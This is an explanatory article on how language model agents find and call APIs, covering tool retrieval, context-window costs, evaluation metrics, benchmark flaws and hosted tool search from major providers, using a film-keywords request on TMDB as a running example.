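# How language model agents find the right API for a request and call it correctly

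## From a request to an API call: the parts of the agent

A language model agent is a program that lets a large language model use other software as well as write text. The model receives a request in plain language, selects outside services that could help, sends them instructions and uses their replies to write an answer. It reaches those services through application programming interfaces, or APIs. An API is a set of requests that one program accepts from others, with fixed rules for what each request must contain and what form the reply takes.

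An agent with three APIs can include all three descriptions in the model's prompt. Large companies and public marketplaces offer hundreds or thousands of APIs, so the agent needs a way to select the few that are relevant to a request. One widely studied design uses a separate component, the API retriever, to search the whole catalogue of descriptions and return a shortlist of perhaps five. A language model, the calling model, receives only the shortlist. It plans the sequence of calls, fills in their details and writes the final answer.

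### One request, two calls

Min, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *GOAT*, which presents a method for training agents on the APIs of a particular service. A user asks for the keywords of the 1994 film "The Shawshank Redemption". The Movie Database (TMDB), a public film database with its own API, files keywords under a film's id, not its title, so the agent has to make two calls. It first calls `GET /search/movie` with the title and reads the film's id, 278, from the result. Then it calls `GET /movie/{movie_id}/keywords` with 278 in place of `{movie_id}`. The reply includes "prison", "friendship" and "corruption", which the agent puts into a sentence for the user.

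Human programmers have the same problem. On TMDB's support forum, a user named denirodrigues asked how to request a film by name, having found only an endpoint that takes an id. The advice was to search for the film first and then request its details by id.

Requests that need more than one call are common. For *RestGPT*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had experts write 100 test requests for a catalogue of 54 TMDB APIs. Five of the requests need a single call, 66 need two, and the rest need three or four.

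### Specifications, calls and the model that writes them

TMDB's API is RESTful, meaning it follows the usual standard for web services. As Song and colleagues explain, a client program sends a request over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The request consists of a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it, and an address that identifies a resource. The reply is normally in JSON, a text format made of named fields. Each combination of method and address is an endpoint, and each endpoint counts as one API in a catalogue like TMDB's.

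An API specification is the text that describes one such function: its name, purpose, parameters and output. Many web services publish theirs in a common format, the OpenAPI Specification. The one for the film search, condensed mainly from R Documentation's *search_movie*, the manual page of an add-on for the R programming language, looks roughly like this:

```
GET /search/movie
Purpose:     search for films by title
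Parameters:  query          the title to look for (required)
             year           keep only films with this release year
             include_adult  whether to include adult titles
             page           which page of results to return
Output:      a list of matching films, each with its id and title
```

A language model cannot send an HTTP request, because all it produces is text. What it writes instead is a function call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and gives a value for each parameter it uses:

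```
{"name": "GET /search/movie",
 "arguments": {"query": "The Shawshank Redemption", "year": 1994}}
```

Here 1994 is the argument value for the parameter `year`. The software around the model recognises the call, sends the real request, appends the reply to the model's text and runs the model again. Commercial systems work the same way. According to *Tool search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, the developer supplies a name, a description and a schema (a machine-readable list of parameters and their types) for each tool. The model produces a block with a tool's name and inputs, and the developer's code runs the tool and returns the result. "Tool" here means a callable API function.

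An instruction-tuned language model writes the API calls. In its first and longest phase of training, a language model learns only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Given a question at this stage, it may well continue with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, after which it tends to do what users ask.

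Tuning a model for conversation does not automatically teach it to use APIs. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models that other groups had tuned for general conversation, and neither completed any of the tool-use tasks. The team then tuned an open model on worked examples of API use. It completed about two thirds of the tasks, with the help of a search procedure that let it back out of failed attempts. Current commercial models handle function calls without this extra tuning, but a developer who wants to run a small open model may still have to train it to call APIs.

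### How the retriever ranks a catalogue

The retriever writes nothing. It ranks specifications by how closely their meaning matches the request, and for this it uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Kong, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *TPTU-v2*, compare the embedding *u* of a request with the embedding *v* of a specification by their cosine similarity:

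sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two arrows makes the result depend only on their directions. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Specifications do not change between requests, so the operator can embed the whole catalogue once and store the embeddings. When a request arrives, the retriever embeds it, scores it against every stored embedding and passes the *k* highest-scoring specifications to the calling model. Qin and colleagues pass on five, as do Min and colleagues. For the film request, a good shortlist contains the search endpoint, the keywords endpoint and three others that the calling model must ignore.

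### Where each part can fail

The keywords endpoint is easy for the retriever to find because its specification shares the word "keywords" with the request. The search endpoint is harder to find because the user didn't ask for a search, which is needed only to get the id. A retriever that scores each specification by its own similarity to the request has no direct way to account for one API depending on another, so it may fill the shortlist with other endpoints about films. If the shortlist omits the search endpoint and the agent retrieves only once, the calling model has to give up or make up an id.

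A retriever can also miss the right endpoint because others resemble it. The documentation index of TMDB has at least six endpoints named "Images", for films, people, collections, and television series, seasons and episodes. At least three are named "Details" and another three "Lists". TMDB also has separate search endpoints for films and television, and a "discover" endpoint that finds films by more than 30 filters. Such short texts give a retriever little information to tell the endpoints apart.

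Even with a perfect shortlist, the calling model can make mistakes. It can call the keywords endpoint first and put the title where the id belongs. It can search correctly but take the wrong film's id from the results, though the `year` argument makes this less likely. It can skip the search and use a possibly wrong id from its training data, or stop after the search and answer with a list of films.

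Real services also return long replies containing much irrelevant data, which are very hard for an agent to read. Song and colleagues gave their agent a component that writes short Python programs to extract the needed fields. When they removed this component, the share of TMDB requests that the agent completed fell from 75% to 46%.

A wrong id from the first step is hard to detect because the second call is still well formed. TMDB will return the keywords of some other film without an error message, and the answer will read as fluently as a correct one.

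### Origins

This research began with very small catalogues. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a search engine for Wikipedia and a second model that answers factual questions. The model wrote a call such as Calculator(400 / 1400) in the middle of its text. The software paused the model, ran the call, inserted the result and let the model continue. The researchers allowed at most one call per input. They needed no retriever because the model had learned all five tools in training.

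Later in 2023, two groups combined a retriever with a fine-tuned model. Qin and colleagues did this for 16,464 web APIs, using training data that ChatGPT generated. Kong and colleagues at SenseTime built their version for a commercial system with many overlapping functions.

Standardisation then made large catalogues easy to obtain. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced MCP, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Before MCP, each connection needed its own code. Under MCP, a service runs a server that publishes the name, description and input schema of each of its tools. An agent can read that list, call a tool and receive the result, and it can connect to many servers at once. MCP Servers, an online directory, lists more than 9,800 servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the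 Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), tool calls over MCP from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level.

### Why the whole catalogue does not go into the prompt

MCP sets the format of tool descriptions but not how many of them the model is given. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that existing implementations put every tool's full schema into the context window, the limited amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once. The schemas share that space with the user's request, the model's own reasoning and the tools' replies.

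How much of the context window a catalogue takes up depends on the length of each specification, and published figures vary a good deal. Anthropic's agent toolkit documentation, *Tool search*, gives 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200 to 400 each. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports about 23,000 tokens for 98 tools, roughly 235 each. Towards the upper end, *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) cites public audits in which GitHub's full MCP server, with 93 tools, takes up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 600 each.

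At 400 tokens per specification, the sums for a catalogue of 1,000 are:

- whole catalogue: 1,000 × 400 = 400,000 tokens
- shortlist of five: 5 × 400 = 2,000 tokens

The whole catalogue is twice the size of a 200,000-token context window, a common reference size in this literature. Even if each entry took only 200 tokens, the catalogue would fill the window exactly and leave no room for the request. The shortlist takes up 1% of the window.

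A language model retains nothing between requests, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) notes, so the software must send the catalogue again every time it runs the model. The film request needs three runs: one to write the search, one to write the keywords call and one to write the answer. Sending the whole catalogue each time uses 1.2 million tokens of specifications in total, compared with 6,000 for the shortlist. Providers can cache the unchanging part of a prompt, which lowers the bill, but the specifications still occupy the context window.

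A larger context window raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A window of one million tokens would easily hold these 1,000 specifications, but specifications of the same size for the 16,464 APIs of Qin and colleagues would take about 6.6 million tokens.

Operators run into the problem well before that. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes agents at the payments company PayPal whose tool schemas took up 140,200 tokens, 70.1% of a 200,000-token window, before the user typed anything. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the coding assistants Cursor and Cline cap the number of active tools at 40 to avoid exhausting the window. Much of the schema text also describes tools that go unused. In the drone system, the 98 schemas filled 60 to 73% of the window of the small models that ran on a laptop,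 yet 39 of the tools were never called by any model in any scored trial.

Extra specifications in the prompt make it harder for the model to choose the right API. Kong and colleagues argue that irrelevant API descriptions interfere with planning even when all the descriptions fit. They add that a real system's functions tend to serve one core purpose, so they overlap enough to confuse both people and models. According to Anthropic, Claude begins to choose less well at 30 to 50 tools. The film catalogue's 54 specifications exceed that range, even though they would take only about 21,600 tokens at 400 each and fit easily. For fewer than ten tools, Anthropic recommends loading them all and not using a search.

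After retrieval, the calling model still has to choose among the selected APIs, and retrieval makes that choice harder in one respect. The retriever selects specifications because they resemble the request, so they also tend to resemble each other, as Kong and colleagues observe. The model may well receive five endpoints that all concern films and have to work out which one returns the id for a given title.

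## Measuring whether the right API was found and called

An agent's wrong answer alone rarely shows which step failed. Researchers therefore score the agent's shortlist of APIs, then its choice of functions, its arguments and its answer. They score the shortlist and the calls against a reference solution, which lists the APIs that a request needs and the calls that answer it.

### Scoring the shortlist

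Let G be the set of needed APIs and R the first *k* specifications that the retriever returns. Recall@k is the share of the needed APIs that appear in R:

recall@k = |G ∩ R| / |G|

The bars count the members of a set, and G ∩ R contains whatever the two sets have in common.

Recall is the same whether a needed API comes first or last in the shortlist. NDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes the order into account. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tool Retrieval with Iterative Feedback from Large Language Models*, adopt it as their main measure. A needed API at rank *i* earns 1 / log₂(*i* + 1), so rank 1 earns 1, rank 2 earns 0.63 and rank 3 earns 0.5. Other APIs earn nothing. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1:

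NDCG@k = (sum of 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) over the ranks *i* ≤ *k* that hold a needed API) / (the same sum for a perfect ranking)

A calling model that receives the whole shortlist can cope with a poor order, but not with a gap. Completeness measures whether there is one:

completeness@k = 1 if every API in G is in R, and 0 otherwise

Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, argue for measuring whether the shortlist contains every tool a task needs. In their example, an agent has to find an issue in Linear, a project-tracking service, and then edit it. If the shortlist includes the editing tool but not the search tool, recall is 50%, but the task fails. In the toolkits of Arcade, the company where the researchers work, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

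These names are not standard. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) defines recall@k as 1 if any needed tool appears among the first *k*. A shortlist with two of three needed APIs therefore scores 1 on this measure, 0.67 on ordinary recall and 0 on completeness.

The same measure on the same benchmark can give different scores in different researchers' set-ups. BM25 is a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. On the web requests in ToolRet, a public benchmark for tool retrieval, Partee and colleagues measured BM25's recall@10 at 40.4%, while the benchmark's creators measured it at 24.6%. Partee and colleagues therefore report how much a retriever improves on BM25 within one set-up, and advise against comparing raw scores across papers.

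### Scoring the calls and the answer

Let P be the set of functions that the calling model called. Selection accuracy compares it with the reference set and ignores arguments:

selection accuracy = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

P ∪ G contains everything in either set. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity. It falls when the model leaves out a needed function or calls an unneeded one.

Invocation accuracy applies the same formula to complete calls, so a call matches only if the function and all its arguments agree with the reference. One wrong argument lowers the score in two ways, because the intended reference call stays unmatched and the faulty call adds an extra member to the union.

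Neither measure detects calls in the wrong order, because a set has no order. Song and colleagues use a correct-path measure for their film requests that does detect this. It requires the reference functions to appear in the right sequence but allows other calls between them and ignores arguments.

Accuracy can also be measured step by step. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines argument accuracy as the share of the calls an agent makes that have correct arguments. An agent that skips two of three required calls and gets the arguments right in the third scores 100%, so argument accuracy needs to be reported with a score for API selection.

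A person or a language model scores task success as 1 if the final answer does what the user asked and 0 if it does not.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks: "What are the keywords of the 1994 film The Shawshank Redemption, and who directed it?" The agent needs three APIs: the film search, the keywords endpoint and the credits endpoint, which lists a film's cast and crew. The retriever returns this shortlist:

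```
1  GET /search/keyword              not needed
2  GET /movie/{movie_id}/keywords   needed
3  GET /discover/movie              not needed
4  GET /search/movie                needed
5  GET /movie/{movie_id}/similar    not needed
```

The credits endpoint is missing, perhaps because the word "directed" does not occur in its specification. The calling model searches for the film correctly, but then passes another film's id to the keywords endpoint. It answers with that film's keywords and leaves out the director. The scores are:

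- recall@5 = 2/3 = 0.67
- NDCG@5 = (0.63 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) = 0.50
- completeness@5 = 0
- selection accuracy = 2/3 = 0.67
- invocation accuracy = 1/4 = 0.25
- task success = 0

Invocation accuracy compares the model's two calls with the three in the reference. One call appears in both, so the union contains four distinct calls. If the retriever had put its two correct APIs at ranks 1 and 2, NDCG would rise to 0.77 and nothing else would change.

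### Locating the fault

This run contains two faults at once. The next table shows what happens to the same request when only one thing goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Recall@5 | Completeness@5 | Selection accuracy | Invocation accuracy | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits endpoint absent from the shortlist | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Credits endpoint present, but the model does not call it | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
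| All three called, keywords with the wrong id | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All calls correct, but the answer names the wrong director | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first score below 1, reading from left to right, shows the stage where the run went wrong. Averages over a whole test set make this harder to see because requests fail at different stages, so several groups have sorted failed runs by hand or by rule.

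*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of five models that had to search 4,450 functions. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the model didn't use it. The models combined functions incorrectly in 7% to 14% of failures and used the right function improperly in 6% to 14%. The benchmark disables the first function an agent tries so that it has to find another way to complete the task, which probably raises the share of search failures. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also much less capable than current ones.

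A tool can be missing from the search results because the retriever ranked it badly or because the agent asked for the wrong thing. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates these two errors. An agent asked to summarise the news and save it as a PDF makes a query error if it searches for one tool that does everything, when the catalogue has one tool for news and another for PDFs. A retrieval error occurs if the agent asks to convert a YouTube video to MP3 and the retriever overlooks a downloader described as extracting audio tracks. Retrieval errors accounted for nearly half of the failed runs by two Claude models with 527 tools.

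By contrast, Partee and colleagues' retriever found every required tool in its first response in 304 of 327 sessions. They attribute one of the 24 required calls it missed to the ranking and the other 23 to how the agent had split up the task. However, their agents had only 100 tools to search, which made ranking easier.

An early error also hides later ones. *ToolWeaver* (2026), which presents a system that chooses among some 47,000 APIs, classifies each failed run by its first error. Choosing the wrong tool accounts for 71% of failures in the simplest group of tasks and 95% in the hardest. Wrong parameters account for 10% to 20% of failures in the simpler groups and 4.9% in the hardest, but the share drops only because so few runs get as far as filling in parameters for the right tool.

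One way to test how retrieval affects an agent is to give the calling model the correct APIs and run the task again. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) examines 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the correct tools but failed when it had to retrieve them. The agent failed to find the tools and gave up in only 12.5% of these tasks. In half, it found and used the correct tools but missed a detail in the instructions, such as the output format. Having to search can evidently harm an agent's work in ways that recall does not measure.

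Mistakes in the final answer get less attention. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) classifies them as "answer synthesis failure", in which an agent uses its tools but does not produce the correct answer. Only measuring task success can reveal these mistakes.

### GOATBench, a full test

Min and colleagues built GOATBench, a benchmark that covers most of these stages. Its 660 tasks draw on a pool of 830 APIs from 293 tools in finance, food, entertainment and travel. All but a few of the APIs come from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web APIs. Each task requires chaining together two APIs (93 tasks), three (417) or four (150). A language model drafted the tasks, and people then checked and annotated them.

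The 360 "seen" tasks use the same APIs and call sequences as the team's generated training data, but with different argument values. The 300 "unseen" tasks use tools absent from that data. The seen tasks are the main test because the method is meant for operators who know in advance which APIs their agent will use.

The benchmark measures selection accuracy and invocation accuracy, both as Jaccard similarities, and success rate, the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 judges to be solved. GPT-4.1 receives the request, the results of the calls and the final answer, and may mark a task as solved only if the answer is based on those results and addresses every part of the request.

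The metrics can rank two agents in opposite orders. These are the scores on seen tasks that combine APIs from different tools:

| Calling model | Selection accuracy | Invocation accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 22.7% | 10.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, no extra training | 9.7% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained by Min and colleagues | 59.4% | 26.5% | 12.3% |

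The trained model matches the reference calls far more often than GPT-4.1 but solves fewer than half as many tasks. There are several possible reasons, which the team did not test. The trained model was trained on the call sequences that the references contain, while GPT-4.1 may reach a correct answer through other APIs, which would lower its selection accuracy. A small model may also make the right calls and then write a poor answer. GPT-4.1 also judges its own work in the first row, which could favour it.

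Invocation accuracy can also mark a reasonable call as wrong when the request allows more than one. In one GOATBench task, the user wants a hotel near the Flixbus coach stations in Paris. The reference solution looks up the stations, picks the one at Charles de Gaulle airport and searches for hotels there, with prices in euros. The user mentioned neither the airport nor a currency. If a call must match the reference exactly, an agent that searches near the Pont de Sèvres station, which is also in the results, gets no credit for that call.

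Mo and colleagues reject exact matching of tools because many tasks have several valid solutions. Instead, they have a language model judge the outcome against a list of points that a successful run must cover. The best judge they tried, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with human annotators on about 80% of the runs, and most others agreed on 60% to 75%. In 45% of the judging errors they analysed, the judge accepted the agent's wrong assumption that it had completed the task. When a judge is wrong on about one run in five, a difference of a few percentage points between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

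### Right answers that the benchmark marks as wrong

Large catalogues contain many APIs that do the same job. If the reference solution names only one of them, a retriever that returns another gets no credit. Qin and colleagues reported an early sign of this. Their calling model completed more tasks with five retrieved APIs than with the APIs labelled as correct, and they explained that similar APIs with better functions could replace many of the labelled ones.

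*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it matters when a benchmark counts equivalent tools as errors. One request in its data asks for historical events on a given date. The benchmark accepts a tool named QueryHistoryToday but marks four others wrong, even though they do the same thing.

They searched for such equivalents in Tool-DE, a benchmark of 7,360 requests, in three stages:

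1. A language model split each request into steps, one for each tool in the reference solution, without naming the tools. This gave 13,506 steps.
2. An embedding model retrieved the 20 closest tools for each step. A second language model compared each of them with the labelled tool and accepted it only if it performed the same operation, returned what the step needed and could run on the information available. In case of doubt it had to say no.
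3. The software combined the accepted tools into complete solutions, and a third language model checked them. It rejected a combination if an operation was missing or if one platform's identifier would have to work on another.

The third stage matters for chained calls. Another website's film search may be as good as TMDB's, but TMDB's keywords endpoint cannot use an id from that website.

At least one alternative tool turned up for 67.9% of the steps. On average, a request had 5.3 valid combinations in place of one. The team then scored each retriever against every valid combination and kept the best result:

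new score = max over all valid combinations C of score(ranking, C)

NDCG@10 rose for all eight general-purpose retrievers tested, by 4.6 to 8.5 percentage points (6.5 on average). For 14.5% of the requests with a known equivalent, the top ten included an equivalent but not the labelled tool.

The apparent benefit of training a retriever for tools also shrank. On the original labels, a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat its untrained counterpart by 6.4 points, and one with 4 billion beat its counterpart by 7.2. With the extra labels, the leads fell to 4.5 and 3.8 points. By this calculation, 30% of the smaller model's gain and 47% of the larger model's came from learning which of several equivalent tools the benchmark labeled as correct.

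The rise in scores is weak evidence unless the new labels are correct. The original solution is always among the valid combinations, so the maximum score can never be lower than the old one, and wrongly accepting a tool can only raise it. Zhu and colleagues judged equivalence from the documentation without running the tools, and people checked only part of the results. But when they replaced the labelled APIs with equivalents in 568 tasks from ToolBench, the benchmark of Qin and colleagues, agents' completion rate was 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than with the original APIs, so many of the equivalents evidently work.

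The figure of 30% to 47% is less certain, because the embedding model that proposed the candidates, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, was also one of the retrievers under test. Tools that it ranked low could not be labelled as valid alternatives, so the new labels probably favour tools that this model ranks highly. The three Qwen3 models gained 7.5 to 8.5 points of NDCG from the new labels, against 4.6 to 6.3 for the other five, and both untrained models in the comparison are Qwen3 models. Missing labels clearly lower retrieval scores, but how much of the benefit of training they account for is uncertain.

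Benchmarks also contain simpler faults. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) reports that one of the 35 sources behind ToolRet is malformed. That source supplies 500 requests, or 6.3% of the total.

### Requests that make retrieval look too easy

The wording of benchmark requests also pushes scores up. The film request shares the word "keywords" with the endpoint it needs, but many people would ask what the film is about. *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) notes that retrievers tend to do better when a request contains terms tied to the tool. Such terms are common when a language model is given the specification and writes the request from it.

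Hathidara and colleagues tested how much this inflates results on ToolBench, whose requests are long and spell out every detail. They generated 500 shorter requests for the same catalogue, in the style of real users, and rejected any that contained the name of a correct tool. They then tested parametric retrievers, which are language models that learn a separate token for every tool and select a tool by generating its token instead of comparing embeddings.

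The main model had a correct tool among its first 50 for 95.7% of the ToolBench requests but only 43.8% of the new ones. Across the eight versions built on the same language model, Gemma3-4B, the drop was 50 to 64 points. Scores did not fall for methods that weren't trained on ToolBench. BM25 rose from 27.8% to 32.4%, and an OpenAI embedding model rose from 47.0% to 55.6%. The embedding model therefore scored higher on the new requests than all eight Gemma3-4B versions, though two versions built on Qwen3.5-4B scored slightly higher still, at 55.8% and 57.0%. Part of the rise for BM25 and the embedding model may come from the scoring, since two thirds of the new requests have at least two correct tools and finding any one of them counts as a success.

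ToolBench's test requests have the same style as its training requests, so a trained retriever can do well by learning that style. This is a more likely cause than words shared between requests and tool descriptions. BM25 uses only shared words, and it did badly on the original requests. Xu and colleagues also found that requests and tool descriptions have fewer words in common than the queries and texts in ordinary document search.

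When Hathidara and colleagues trained the main model on short requests, its score on the short test requests doubled to 87.8%, but its score on the long ones fell from 95.7% to 86.6%.

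## Choosing how the agent finds its tools

The operator of an agent with a large tool catalogue has four main designs to choose from. The software can put every tool's specification in the prompt. It can run a retriever first and include only the specifications the retriever selects. It can give the model a search function so that the model can look for tools during the task. Or the operator can train the model on the catalogue until it can name the right tool from memory, which stores the catalogue in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

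| Design | How the model gets a tool | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every tool | Reads all the specifications | Tokens in every run | Picks a similar tool, or writes no valid call |
| Retriever first | Reads a shortlist | Building and running an index | A needed tool is missing and the model cannot look again |
| Search during the task | Writes a search and reads the results | An extra step for each search | A poor search or ranking, or the agent stops looking too soon |
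| Catalogue in the weights | Generates the tool's name | Training, repeated when tools change | Unfamiliar wording, or little knowledge of what the tool does |

### Every tool in the prompt

Listing every tool in the prompt is the simplest design, and it avoids the risk that a search component will miss a tool the model needs. However, the list uses tokens, and the model becomes less accurate as the list grows, which Anthropic says happens at 30 to 50 tools.

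Small models also become less accurate over the same range of tool counts. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports results on 500 requests for three small models, all now old. GPT-4o-mini chose the right tool 98.2% of the time with 10 tools, 92.4% with 50 and 88.2% with 100. Between 10 and 100 tools, accuracy fell by 9 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

With a few hundred tools, a small model may fail to write a call at all. Caldeira (2026), in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, merged the functions from one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of function calls, into a shared catalogue of 443. Each model answered 200 requests with all 443 tools in the prompt, and again with about ten that a retriever had selected. These are the shares of requests for which it named a correct function:

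| Model | All 443 tools | Ten retrieved tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% | 84.5% | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 87.0% | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 91.0% | 12 |

The full catalogue of 443 tools took up about 60,000 tokens, and the ten tools about 1,400. The two small Llama models usually failed on the full catalogue because they produced no valid call, while Qwen2.5 7B mostly called the wrong function. With ten tools, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion-parameter one did with the full catalogue.

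Retrieval was unusually easy in this test. The requests often share words with the function names, and simple word matching did about as well as embeddings. The scores also don't measure argument accuracy, which retrieval barely improved. All four models date from 2024.

Larger and newer models lose much less accuracy as the catalogue grows. *JTPRO* (2026) gives results for GPT-5 with 500 and 1,000 tools in three set-ups. Doubling the catalogue lowered the share of correct tool choices by 2.0 to 5.4 points. The share of requests where both the tool and the arguments were right changed by less than two points in either direction.

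*TRACER* (2026) compares full lists with short ones for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026. On a set of 128 tools, GPT-5.4 chose the right tool 4.7 points more often when given only five. Two of the other three models also did better with five, and Grok-4 did about equally well. But on a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did best with the full list, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points. The short list's advantage also tended to grow as the catalogue shrank, although a shorter full list should do less harm if length is the problem. TRACER selects tools based on the steps an agent has already taken, so part of the short list's advantage may come from that information.

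The number of tools is only a rough guide to how hard the choice is. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that accuracy also falls when similar tools are added to a catalogue. Anthropic reports in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

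Training can reverse the decline for a small, fixed set of tools. *TimeART* (2026) presents a model trained to use 21 tools for analysing time series. As the number of available tools rose from 5 to 21, the model's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.1%, while that of Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to use these tools, fell from 43.5% to 40.3%.

### A retriever before the model

A retriever saves most of the tokens that listing every tool would use, without an extra run of the language model. But retrieval also gets harder as the catalogue grows. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly when the software matched the request directly against the tools. Its example is a pair of thermodynamic calculators with slightly different input assumptions. Such near-duplicates have similar embeddings and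 can push the right tool out of the shortlist.

Retrieving with the user's own words also works badly when a task needs a tool that the user did not mention, like the film search in the keywords example. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which a language model first describes the functions it expects to need. For the film request, it might invent `find_film(title)` and `get_keywords(film_id)`. The retriever then uses each invented function as a separate query to find similar real tools.

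On ToolBench's 46,984 endpoints, agents that planned first did better on requests that needed several tools, while agents that retrieved first did better on requests that needed one. The planning step roughly doubled the cost of running the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the method request by request. The similarity score of the top-ranked tool could guide the choice, since the retriever computes it anyway.

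Agents can also search a large catalogue level by level. AnyTool, which Du, Wei and Zhang introduced in 2024, uses the structure of the RapidAPI marketplace, where each category contains tools and each tool contains APIs. One language model agent selects categories, other agents select tools within them, and others select the APIs. No agent has to read the whole catalogue, but the search takes many model runs, and if the first agent leaves out the right category, the later agents don't see the APIs in it.

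### Hosted tool search, step by step

In hosted tool search, the company that provides the model also runs the search. Anthropic launched its version in November 2025. For the film request, it could work like this:

1. The developer sends all the tool definitions to Anthropic's API and sets `defer_loading` to true for those that the model doesn't need at the start.
2. The API leaves the deferred definitions out of the prompt. The model receives a search tool and any tools that the developer did not defer.
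3. The model searches for "film keywords".
4. The API compares the search with the tools' names and descriptions. It adds the full definitions of the best matches to the model's context, by default up to five in Anthropic's agent toolkit.
5. The model reads that the keywords endpoint needs a film id. It searches again for a way to find a film by title, and then calls the two endpoints in order.

The main advantage over a single round of retrieval is that the model can read one tool's specification and then search again for a tool that supplies what the first one requires.

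Anthropic offers two built-in search methods, BM25 and regular expressions (patterns that text must match). Developers can also supply their own, such as one based on embeddings. In the company's example with more than 50 tools, searching for tools cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Each search adds a round trip, but the definitions it finds stay available for later calls. In the agent toolkit, they stay until the software condenses that part of the conversation to save space. The toolkit supports up to 10,000 tools.

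OpenAI and Google use the same `defer_loading` setting, but their models start with more information. OpenAI's guide *Tool search* describes two arrangements for GPT-5.4 and later models. If the developer defers individual functions, the model still receives every function's name and description at first, but not its parameter schema. If the developer groups functions into a "namespace" or an MCP server, the model at first receives only the group's name and description. OpenAI recommends groups, with fewer than ten functions in each namespace, partly because it has mainly trained its models to search them. The grouped arrangement is a two-level version of the search in AnyTool.

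*Introducing Tool Retrieval in the Gemini API* (Loher and Kassner, 2026) announced Google's preview of Tool Retrieval on 19 November. *Google adds Tool Retrieval to let AI agents manage hundreds of tools* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model receives the name and description of each deferred function. The model requests a function by name, the API loads its parameter schema, and the model writes the call, all within a single API request. The feature works with Gemini 3.6 and later models.

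These differences matter for a large catalogue. The earlier example of 1,000 specifications needed 400,000 tokens to list everything. If the name and description take up 50 of the 400 tokens in each specification, the first prompt would instead contain roughly this much tool text:

- every name and description: 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 tokens
- the descriptions of 100 groups, at 50 tokens each: 5,000 tokens
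- a search tool alone, by Anthropic's figure: 500 tokens

When the prompt contains every tool's name and description, the model can find a tool even if a search would have ranked it poorly, but it has to choose from a long list. When the prompt contains only groups of tools, the model may miss every tool in a group whose description is vague. If the model has only a search tool, it can find only the tools that the search returns.

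All three companies keep the start of the prompt unchanged when new tool definitions arrive, so the provider can reuse its cached work. OpenAI adds the definitions at the end of the context for this reason, and Newsroom America's *Google Adds Tool Retrieval to Gemini API to Cut Token Costs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google.

### Who runs the search

Server-side search needs little work from the developer, who declares the tools while the provider handles the index and the lookup. In client-side search, which both OpenAI and Google offer, the model writes a search request and stops. The developer's application then looks up suitable tools and returns their definitions, and the model continues. Each search adds a round trip.

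Client-side search suits a company that already has its own retriever, or whose users have different permissions. The application can also return tools that were not in the original request, for instance after a user connects a new service mid-conversation. OpenAI advises developers to check the definitions of these added tools carefully and expose only trusted ones.

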